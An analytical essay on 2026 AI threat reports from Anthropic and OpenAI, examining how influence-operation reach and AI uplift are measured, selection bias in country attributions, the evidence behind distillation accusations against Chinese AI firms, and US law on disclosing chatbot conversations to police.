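Both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories, and the companies' 2026 cases fall into the first five.

| Category | How far the content spread | Cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts |
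| Two | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or new communities on one platform | LKM's news sites, a Malaysian election platform, Iranian exiles |
| Three | New communities on several platforms | Iranian state bodies, Bangladeshi false news, the Emirati campaign |
| Four | Mainstream media | Radio Lengo Songo |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeated it | The Russian research centre in Latin America |
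| Six | It led to a policy response or other action, or called for violence | None |

The scale is useful because it separates output from reach. LKM published thousands of articles but rated only a Two. The scale also doesn't need a comparison case, since investigators can look for the content and see where it appeared. But it measures only exposure, and a radio programme that reaches a whole country may persuade nobody. To show an effect on opinion, researchers would have to compare people who heard the programme with similar people who did not.

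The ratings also depend on how much investigators can see, so a rating is better read as the minimum reach they could prove. Anthropic gave the Emirati campaign a Three because it could not confirm that the campaign had attracted broad public attention or affected policy. If UN officials had acted on the ghost-written testimony, the campaign would have been a Six.

Anthropic has not applied the scale consistently. It rated the Malaysian platform Two because the material was on several platforms but had not spread to real communities. It rated the Bangladeshi operation Three, although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By the definition it used for Malaysia, the Bangladeshi operation should also have been a Two. It gave no rating to four accounts producing material for Russian state media, although it wrote that state broadcasters achieved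 the widest real reach of any operation in the report.

Operators' own figures are even less reliable. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform sold access to about a thousand fake accounts, and its dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the totals, and a customer who paid for influence may have received only bot views.

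OpenAI's highest rating involves a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Latin American operation was the first Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, in which they claimed successes. They had reason to exaggerate to a superior, so each claim needs independent evidence, such as the published article or the politician's post.

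### How much AI adds

Uplift is the added capability an actor gets from AI. Anthropic defines it as the extra harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. Uplift needs a comparison case more than the other measures do because it is a difference between two situations, but the reports cover only the one with AI.

A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but we can't tell how much time Claude saved without knowing how long the same people took before they used it. Klein's estimate that GTG-1002's work would have required a team of about ten does make a comparison, but it is an expert's guess, since no such team did the work.

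The amount of use is a poor measure of how much a model helped someone. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged the uplift limited because its safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical work, data analysis and planning. Another customer used a much stronger model to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour.

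ARiES does not measure uplift either, despite the word "enablement" in its name, because no part of the score estimates what the user could have done alone. It even gives more points to skilled users, who may need the least help.

Researchers cannot randomly assign criminals to work with or without AI. But a company could ask professional security testers to repeat part of an attack on a practice network, some with the model and some without it, and publish the difference in their results. The testers' skills and motives would not exactly match a criminal's, but the test would provide the missing comparison.

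Without such tests, people can easily mistake a lack of novelty for a lack of uplift. Attackers who can suddenly reach far more targets are more dangerous, even if their methods are familiar. Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported OpenAI's finding in October 2025 that threat actors were mostly improving existing tactics instead of inventing new ones. Anthropic agreed in 2026 that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique, but argued that AI had made familiar attacks much cheaper.

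### Why the same countries keep appearing

Published cases can give a false picture of who is responsible for misuse, because investigators find some countries' operations more easily than others'. This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts the result. If two countries each ran 100 operations and a company published every one it detected, the country whose operations were easier to detect would appear in more of the published cases.

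| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 10% |
| Published cases | 40 | 10 |
| Share of published cases | 80% | 20% |

If countries A and B each run 100 operations, and a company detects 40% of A's and 10% of B's, it will publish 40 cases for A and 10 for B. Country A will look four times as active, although the two are equally active. The counts alone cannot reveal the error, because the company would publish the same numbers if A ran 400 operations, B ran 100, and it detected 10% of each. If the company then hired people who read country B's language and detected 20% of B's 100 operations, its published cases for B would double and look like a surge.

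Anthropic's September 2026 report has 39 cases with a GTG label, and OpenAI published six cases between June and October 2026.

| Origin | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| China | 16 | 2 |
| Russia | 5 | 2 |
| Iran | 5 | 1 |
| Other countries | 8 | 1 |
| No country given | 5 | 0 |

China, Russia and Iran account for 26 of Anthropic's 39 cases and five of OpenAI's six. Seven of Anthropic's Chinese cases are accusations of distillation, and without them the three countries' share of its cases falls from 67% to 59%. The table leaves out Anthropic's five biology cases because the company withheld the countries' names.

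Even this simple count requires some choices. The table assigns the Central African radio operation to Russia, though its user was in Bangui. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes a fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel. The table also assigns this one to Russia, because OpenAI thought the accounts probably originated in Russia.

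One possible reason for the pattern is that these three governments run many such operations. Researchers and prosecutors with no connection to AI companies have documented plenty of them, so the companies have not invented the threat. But the counts do not show that these countries are responsible for two thirds of it.

The companies' access rules probably inflate the three countries' share. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone there who uses it must hide their location or go through a reseller. Doing so attracts attention and gives Anthropic a reason to ban the user without proving any harm. It banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules and might never have become a case. But the rules may also hide cases from these countries, because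 they push some users towards other models, where Anthropic cannot see them.

The companies' choices also affect which cases appear in the reports. OpenAI's stated aims include "preventing the use of AI tools by authoritarian regimes", and its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) is about "foreign threat actors" and what it calls "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Both clusters in that report came from China because China was its subject. OpenAI's broader June 2025 collection also included cases from Cambodia and the Philippines. Tips can affect the selection too. The case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the only one in the table from outside the three countries, began with a lead from WhatsApp.

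Anthropic's choices of whom to name do not seem to follow American foreign policy closely, since it also accused Emirati officials and exposed French, Turkish and Israeli-Singaporean companies. But neither company named an American actor in these reports, although both have many American customers. North Korea is also missing, but that is not good evidence that its hackers have stopped using AI.

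The mix of countries also varies by type of misuse. China, Russia and Iran account for eight of the ten cases in Anthropic's surveillance chapter but only three of the nine in its chapter on influence operations, none of them Chinese. OpenAI's June report was entirely about Chinese influence operations, so reading only one company's account could mislead someone about China's share of these operations. Access rules alone cannot explain the difference between Anthropic's two chapters, because they apply to propagandists and police alike. It would help if the companies published how many investigations they had opened for each country and how many they had closed without a report.

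### Threats to civil society

Security firms' reports had a similar imbalance in the 2010s. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) studied 629 reports by commercial firms and 71 by independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware.

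"A Tale of Two Cybers" argued that firms publish reports as advertising, and therefore prefer unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble their paying customers. Charities seldom pay for expensive protection. Of the 57 commercial reports on the Russian group APT28, for example, only 15 mentioned civil society, although one firm that measured the group's targets in a phishing campaign found that 36% were activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations.

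When the commercial reports named a state behind an attack on civil society, it was also China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. In the independent reports the figure was about 35%, and the other governments named included Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The independent centres, one of which is directed by Deibert (the Citizen Lab in Toronto), are also biased, because they set out to study civil society. But the centres' work shows that the firms left out cases they could have reported.

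Anthropic's 2026 surveillance cases do not fit the main finding. Most involve dissidents, religious minorities, exiles or ordinary citizens, and one involves a commercial surveillance vendor. This is probably because an AI developer's investigation starts with the people running an operation rather than its victims. Anthropic could see a Chinese analyst compiling files on Tibetan Buddhists whether or not the Buddhists could afford a security firm.

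The cases fit the rest of the pattern better. Anthropic prefers notable and new cases, much as the security firms prefer unusual techniques, so routine harassment of a small charity could still go unreported. The three countries account for 80% of the surveillance cases, which is much closer to the commercial firms' 88% than to the independent centres' 35%, though ten cases are too few to prove much.

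That share may also be high because many other governments buy surveillance tools ready-made. The Israeli-Singaporean vendor S2T was probably building its system for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. Anthropic saw the vendor's engineers using Claude, so the case counts as Israeli-Singaporean. Any Gulf government that bought the finished product would not appear in the count.

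## Accusing a competitor of copying a model

In seven of the 16 Chinese cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses AI companies of distillation, or secretly training their own models on Claude's replies. These companies compete with Anthropic for customers, so it could gain from accusing them, whereas it gains little from blaming one gang rather than another for a romance scam. Anthropic was also the alleged victim, and in 2026 it asked the American government for measures that would hurt these competitors.

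### What the American companies alleged

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models.

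Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the same day that it had detected more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It called such copying a form of intellectual property theft but named no culprit, and wrote that the attempts it saw came from researchers and private companies "all over the world".

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for 150,000, less than 1% of the total, but Anthropic listed it first.

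In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of copying its model in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. The letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The September report covered seven companies. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured, and said Alibaba had also used Claude to develop its own systems for training models. It said Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had used Claude to clean and grade training data. It also said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax had run a resale service through a shell company. It accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of, among other things, using their own customers' conversations.

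### Totals and daily rates

Anthropic gave a total for five of the seven companies, but the totals cover periods of different lengths. In the daily averages below, "between May and July" is taken to mean all 92 days of those months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
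| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent about three and a half times as much traffic per day as Moonshot. Zhipu's daily rate was four fifths of Moonshot's, though its total was small by comparison.

A daily rate can mislead too, because a short period may contain only the busiest days. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, or about 300,000 a day. If those ten days were among the 17 in the table, the other seven averaged fewer than 60,000 exchanges. If Anthropic had reported only those ten days, Zhipu would have ranked above Moonshot. Anthropic did not explain why it chose 14 days for DeepSeek and three months for Moonshot.

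The two figures for Alibaba are hard to compare. The June letter's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average between 2.2 and 2.7 million a day for the eight weeks after 5 June, depending on how much of the earlier traffic fell in May. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a daily peak of nearly 3 million, but the campaign would have had to stay close to that peak for two months after Anthropic reported it to the Senate. Anthropic may instead have found older traffic that it had missed, or changed its counting method, and it should have explained the difference.

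Anthropic gave no time periods for its February accusations, so daily rates cannot be calculated for them. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in about four hours. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

The totals also don't show how much useful material each company obtained. An exchange may be anything from a short question to a long programming session. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in those ten days to clean material it had already collected. A count of the words in Claude's replies, excluding the cleaning and ordinary office work, would be more informative.

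Even a perfect count of the traffic would leave most of the accusation unproved. Anthropic made three claims that each need their own evidence: that a company's staff sent the traffic, that the company trained a model on the replies, and that the replies explain why the model is good.

### Who sent the traffic

In February Anthropic gave reasons for its attributions, which it had not done when it accused Chinese state hackers three months earlier. It cited network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and showed synchronized activity, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and nearly half of it moved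 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

The links to individual employees are the strongest evidence here, provided that nobody else was using their names. The rapid move to a new model is much weaker evidence, because any keen customer might do the same. The match with MiniMax's product plans falls somewhere in between. AI companies release models so often that a burst of traffic will usually come shortly before a release.

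Anthropic published its conclusions, some totals and an approximation of one prompt, but not the addresses, the payment links or the details that matched the staff profiles. It had good reasons to withhold some of this, including the researchers' privacy, but it should not have said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome".

In September Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions to specific companies but explained less about how it had reached them. It described the fake accounts behind Alibaba's traffic without saying what connected them to Alibaba. It also did not say how it had divided the traffic from accounts that DeepSeek and Xiaomi shared, so some exchanges may be counted in the wrong company's total.

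MiniMax's resale service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own or any other Chinese model. Anthropic took this to suggest that MiniMax had set up the service to harvest conversations for training. That inference is an odd basis for the case, because people in China can use Chinese models without a reseller, so selling only American ones would make commercial sense. MiniMax's concealment of its ownership is more suspicious, but a company that breaks Anthropic's rules by reselling Claude has a reason to hide its ownership, whatever it does with the conversations. Anthropic also did not say how it discovered who owned the shell company.

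A programmer at Alibaba who fixes a bug with Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but is not using Claude to train a rival model. Anthropic distinguished between Alibaba's distillation and its other uses of Claude, but did not say whether the 151 million exchanges included both.

OpenAI's memo gives some support to the case against DeepSeek, because OpenAI has its own records. Google's report does not support the case against any particular company, although people have used it that way. Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said in written testimony for a House hearing in April that all the major American AI companies, "including Google, Anthropic, and xAI", had accused Chinese companies of such attacks. He cited Google's threat tracker, but in February Google had blamed companies and researchers around the world.

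Google's wording also raises the question of why Anthropic named only Chinese companies. This may be partly because Anthropic calls distillation illicit only when it is covert, and Chinese companies can use Claude only by hiding who they are. An American start-up could train on Claude's replies from an account in its own name and so be less covert. Anthropic did not say whether it had found any customers doing this or what it had done about them.

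### What happened to the replies

A company that collects Claude's replies might train on them, use them to test its own model, or throw most of them away. An investigator needs evidence from inside the company to prove that it trained on them.

Anthropic sometimes had such evidence because the companies it accused also used Claude for the engineering. Anthropic reported that SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation, then launch and monitor the training runs. If the conversations show a training run starting with a file of Claude's replies, there is little doubt that SenseTime trained a model on them. Anthropic would only have needed to publish a short, redacted extract to let readers judge.

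Anthropic made its claims about other companies with varying certainty. It stated as fact that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but did not say how it knew. It said that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training, and that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect developers' conversations, which it later ran through Claude. These differences are useful, but most readers will have noticed only the phrase "high confidence" near the top. Anthropic used that phrase about which companies had run the campaigns, and it does not automatically cover what they did with the results.

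Outsiders can examine the finished model for signs of copying, but the signs are ambiguous. A model may sound like Claude, or even introduce itself as Claude, because its developer trained it on Claude's replies or because it picked this up from the many Claude replies on the public web. A developer that suspects copying could get better evidence by putting rare, harmless patterns into its model's replies to suspicious accounts and checking whether a rival's next model reproduces them. If it gave a sealed description of the patterns to a third party beforehand, it could later show that it had chosen them in advance.

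### How much copying explains

The most ambitious claim is that copying explains the quality of Chinese models. In February Anthropic wrote that the apparently rapid advances of the companies it had named "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its stated evidence showed that the companies had collected a lot of replies, but not how much those replies had improved their models.

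In September Anthropic added that its own research had found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. This makes the claim more plausible, but it does not show how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without Claude, since their developers also have their own engineers, data and computing power. Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without Claude's replies. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

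Dates can rule out some explanations of a model's quality. According to Anthropic, most of Xiaomi's traffic began as the free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending. Replies that Xiaomi collected then might improve its next model, but they cannot explain the quality of MiMo-V2-Pro, which developers were already using. Anthropic could have compared the traffic dates with the training and release dates of every model it mentioned.

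The Kimi K3 dispute shows how quickly the claims get confused with one another. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026: *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen 2026: *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two months later, Anthropic's chapter on distillation named only one company, Zhipu, as having tried to distil Fable, and Zhipu gave up.

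### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic's most obvious interest is commercial. Chinese companies offer cheaper models, and some give theirs away. A report that Moonshot copies its competitors and leaks its customers' secrets would put off a business choosing between Claude and Kimi. Anthropic also used the Zhipu case to praise its newer model, Fable. It wrote that Zhipu had abandoned Fable because of its safeguards and moved to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. To its credit, Anthropic admitted that they had also thought the safeguards on its own Claude Opus 4.6 were weaker.

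Anthropic also has an interest in export controls, since it has long supported American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. If Chinese companies build excellent models despite the limits, people may conclude that the limits have failed. In the same February post as the accusations, Anthropic argued that the progress came partly from copying, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the accusations strengthened the case for controls. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) mentioned the accusations and the case for controls together in its first sentence.

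The argument has some merit, because a company needs chips to train on whatever it collects. But it also lets supporters of export controls explain away almost any evidence, by crediting the controls if Chinese companies fall behind and alleging copying if they catch up. Anthropic could avoid this by saying in advance what kind of Chinese progress it would accept as genuine.

The June letter also had a political purpose. Anthropic sent it ahead of a scheduled Senate hearing on AI and urged the Trump administration to do more to stop distillation, according to The Edge Singapore. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, asked Congress to penalise China through "export controls on advanced American compute". Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, pointed out in the same article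 that sending questions to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it. Existing controls therefore do not cover the conduct Anthropic complained about, and tighter limits on chips would punish the accused companies without stopping the queries.

Anthropic also argued that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Missing safeguards matter to the public as well as to Anthropic's business, and anyone can test whether a freely available Chinese model will help with, say, a cyberattack. If it did, that would justify concern about the model wherever its abilities came from, but it would not show that the developer had copied Claude.

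The accusations could have hurt Anthropic with investors as well as helped it. In June the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jay Ritter, an expert on such offerings, told Osmonbekov that Alibaba's alleged copying could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits, and he expected the doubts to dominate. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought that copying might instead show that the original was valuable.

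If Ritter was right, Anthropic's report might have made investors value the company less, which is a modest reason to believe the report. But a company may accept that risk to win government protection, and the report blamed any loss of Anthropic's lead on cheating by others. Since Anthropic had reasons both for and against publishing, judging the evidence is better than guessing at the motive.

OpenAI's motives are similar. The title of its February letter to the House committee mentioned "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which sounds more like a campaign for national support than an investigation. Anthropic did better in this respect in its September chapter on distillation, which ended with the company's own defences and made no requests of the government.

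### The accused companies' answers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the accusations in the February post by the time TechInformed covered it. Alibaba had no comment for The Edge Singapore on the June letter, and had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time it published its article.

The Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's commerce ministry later made the same point and denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the American research centre CSET. Neither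 response addresses the fake accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate when the owner of the original model allows it.

An accused company's silence is poor evidence of guilt. Its lawyers may advise it to say nothing, and an innocent company would struggle to prove its innocence without showing outsiders its training data. Anthropic could help accused companies respond usefully by giving each one a list of the suspect accounts and time to reply before publication. Alibaba might then identify some of the accounts as a contractor's, or deny any connection to them.

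A lawsuit would force both sides to produce evidence, but Anthropic had not announced one when it made its first accusations in February. American courts would also struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China. Without a trial, the accusations can gain authority just by being repeated. By the end, Just Security's article said the February disclosures had "established" systematic copying, and it called for the government to impose trade restrictions and then sanctions. The disclosures were the American companies' own accounts, and the accused had not tested them.

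### The charge of double standards

Many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. It also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the reaction to the February accusations as "notably skeptical". Elon Musk declared Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". He was not neutral, since his company xAI competes with Anthropic and, according to Mahmood, has made distillation accusations of its own.

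Just Security replies that the two kinds of conduct differ because the Chinese companies allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, whereas authors can sue an American AI company in an American court. It adds that the government has a security interest in the matter regardless of how the American companies behaved.

The reply is right about the accounts, because the theft of credit cards and API keys harms their owners whatever one thinks about training data. It is less convincing about the copying itself. An author whose book Anthropic took without permission has much the same complaint as a developer whose model Alibaba copied, and Just Security acknowledges that the law is unclear on whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it complained mainly about the fraud and less about the loss of its "capabilities".

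However, the charge doesn't affect whether Anthropic is right about who sent the 151 million exchanges, even if the company did pirate books.

### Safeguards against the conflict of interest

Anthropic's defenders can say that it had to do the investigating, because only the developer has the logs needed to count the exchanges and connect the accounts. But this exclusive access also makes the conflict of interest more serious, because no outsider can check the findings.

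As a safeguard, a company could separate its investigators from its policy staff. The investigators would decide who was responsible, and how sure they were, before anyone who lobbies the government learned of the case. The policy staff could use the published findings but would have no say in their wording or timing, so they could not delay an accusation until Congress was discussing AI. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since investigators who own shares in the company still gain when a competitor suffers.

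The company should also declare its interests alongside the accusation, as medical researchers do when a drug company pays them. In September, Anthropic could have written that it competes with all seven companies, supports export controls that would restrict them, and was planning to sell shares. This would have taken one sentence and would not have hurt its credibility with readers who already knew about these interests.

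Neither measure would let anyone check the facts, so a developer should also let an outside reviewer, bound by confidentiality, examine the relevant logs. The reviewer would need to see how the developer linked the accounts, which links it rejected, and a sample of the traffic it judged innocent. Confirmation from another American AI company is worth less, because that company competes with the same Chinese rivals.

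A reviewer could check the relayed conversations against records held outside Anthropic. If Moonshot passed a customer's request to Claude, the customer and Anthropic should both have a copy. The reviewer could ask willing Kimi customers for a few requests and search for them in Anthropic's logs. The routing services that carried many of Xiaomi's conversations may also have records to compare. A match would confirm that the text had reached Claude, and the reviewer wouldn't have to trust Anthropic or get Moonshot's cooperation.

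Anthropic's logs cannot show how much Claude improved a rival's model. The reviewer could invite the accused company to show its training records on the same confidential terms. If the company refused, the reviewer should report that the question was still open, and Anthropic should stop presenting the answer as known.

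## Telling police, governments, victims and other companies

When a developer publishes a report, it tells everyone at once, including the people it accuses. It can also privately tell the police, an intelligence agency, the victims, or a competitor whose service the same actor is using. Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that in each case it had "shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate", but did not say which authorities it had told or what it had given them. Users have good reason to ask, because being reported to the police can bring armed officers to their door, which is far more serious than losing an account.

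### What American law lets a company volunteer

The main federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from voluntarily disclosing the contents unless an exception applies. A company may disclose contents when this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may give the police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. It may also give contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

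The "inadvertently" exception fits threat investigators poorly because they read conversations on purpose, unlike a technician who notices a threat while repairing a mail server. The property exception probably covers hackers who use stolen accounts, since they harm the developer itself. It is harder to apply to a paying customer who uses the model to spy on other people.

The act is less strict about customer records, such as names, payment details and login addresses. A company may give these to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the act defines as an American federal, state or local body. A developer may therefore give a scammer's email address to a bank, or to the police in another country, more freely than to the FBI.

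| Recipient | Text of conversations | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| American police or agencies | Only under an exception, such as an emergency | Only under an exception |
| Foreign police | Only under an exception, and the emergency one does not mention them | Allowed |
| Victims and other companies | Only under an exception | Allowed |

The company's own privacy promises and other countries' data protection laws still apply.

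It is also unsettled whether the act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind. Someone who types a prompt is writing to the company's software, so a court might treat the company as the message's intended recipient, and recipients are free to disclose messages. The act's protection for stored data also depends partly on the company having no authority to read the data for purposes other than storing or processing it, and AI developers reserve that authority. A cautious company will assume the act applies until a court decides otherwise.

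A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers hacking. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and each other despite other laws. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat, and those that comply get some protection from lawsuits. A malicious domain or a method of attack qualifies as an indicator, but a propagandist's drafts or a threat to shoot someone would not.

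This act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A company that relies on it in late 2026 needs to check that it is in force on the day of the disclosure, because the older restrictions apply whenever it is not.

### When the authorities ask

American police can demand basic account details with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge. To get the text of conversations, they normally need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. OpenAI (2026) follows this division in its rules for government requests, and also asks agencies to identify the account and the period they want. These limits matter because a chatbot account may hold years of somebody's private thoughts.

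OpenAI published these totals for July to December 2025.

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other records | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| Text and files | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |

OpenAI refused or could not meet nine of the ten emergency requests. The totals don't show whether the police exaggerated the danger, the police left out required details, or OpenAI was too strict. The totals also exclude national security requests, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported "0-249", so there may have been anywhere from none to almost as many as all the other requests together.

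Police may also seek a warrant to find out who wrote a particular prompt, rather than to get the records of a known person. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from a warrant that had required Google to identify anyone who searched for a particular address before a fatal arson attack. A similar warrant would require an AI developer to search all its users' conversations to find the person who wrote the prompt.

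OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the warning would put someone in danger. Foreign police often have to request data under a treaty between governments, which can take many months. On request, OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days and then for another 90. The conversations may no longer exist if an investigator abroad starts late or the treaty request takes more than six months.

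### When a company's search becomes the government's

The US Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting for themselves. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder in a tube, and called federal drug agents. An agent looked inside the parcel again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant to see what the employees had already seen. He would have needed one to intrude further on the owner's privacy, but the court thought the test did not do so, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

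*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied this reasoning to email. Software at AOL recognised one of four images attached to a message as known child sexual abuse material. AOL forwarded the message, without anyone there opening it, to the national clearinghouse for such reports, where an analyst opened it and all four images. A federal appeals court held that the clearinghouse was a government body, or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst's search had gone further than AOL's. Courts later let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

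Suppose a developer's staff read 40 of a user's 300 conversations and send all 300 to the FBI. Under *Jacobsen*, agents can read those 40 without a warrant, but they should get one for the other 260. A conversation that only a classifier has examined is closer to the unopened email, and the argument for reading it without a warrant is weaker than it was in *Ackerman*. AOL's software had matched a known image, so the image's content was almost certain, whereas a classifier's score is a guess. Having a person read a conversation before the company refers it therefore protects both innocent users and a later prosecution.

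A company can also become the government's agent before it has read anything. Courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had purposes of its own. How this applies to a developer depends on what the agency asks for:

- The FBI passes on a domain used in an attack, and the developer searches its records so that it can ban the account. This is probably still a private search, because the developer is protecting its own service.

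- The FBI names a suspect and asks the developer to read that person's conversations. If the developer had no reason of its own to look, it is acting for the FBI, which needs a warrant.

- The developer is about to ban an account, and the FBI asks it to leave the account open and keep reading for a month. The search began as the company's own and became the government's.

Developers should therefore record who proposed each search and why, and ask for a warrant when an agency proposed it for its own purposes. Otherwise, a court may exclude the evidence. That risk deters police and prosecutors, but not an intelligence agency with no plans for a trial. Most foreign hackers could not challenge the search, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners' property abroad, but an American whose messages pass through the same proxy reseller as the hackers'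 could challenge it.

The Stored Communications Act governs whether a company may send material to government agents, and the Fourth Amendment governs how much of that material the agents may look at without a warrant.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

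OpenAI has confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Its vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". According to The Republic, the company's threshold for a referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

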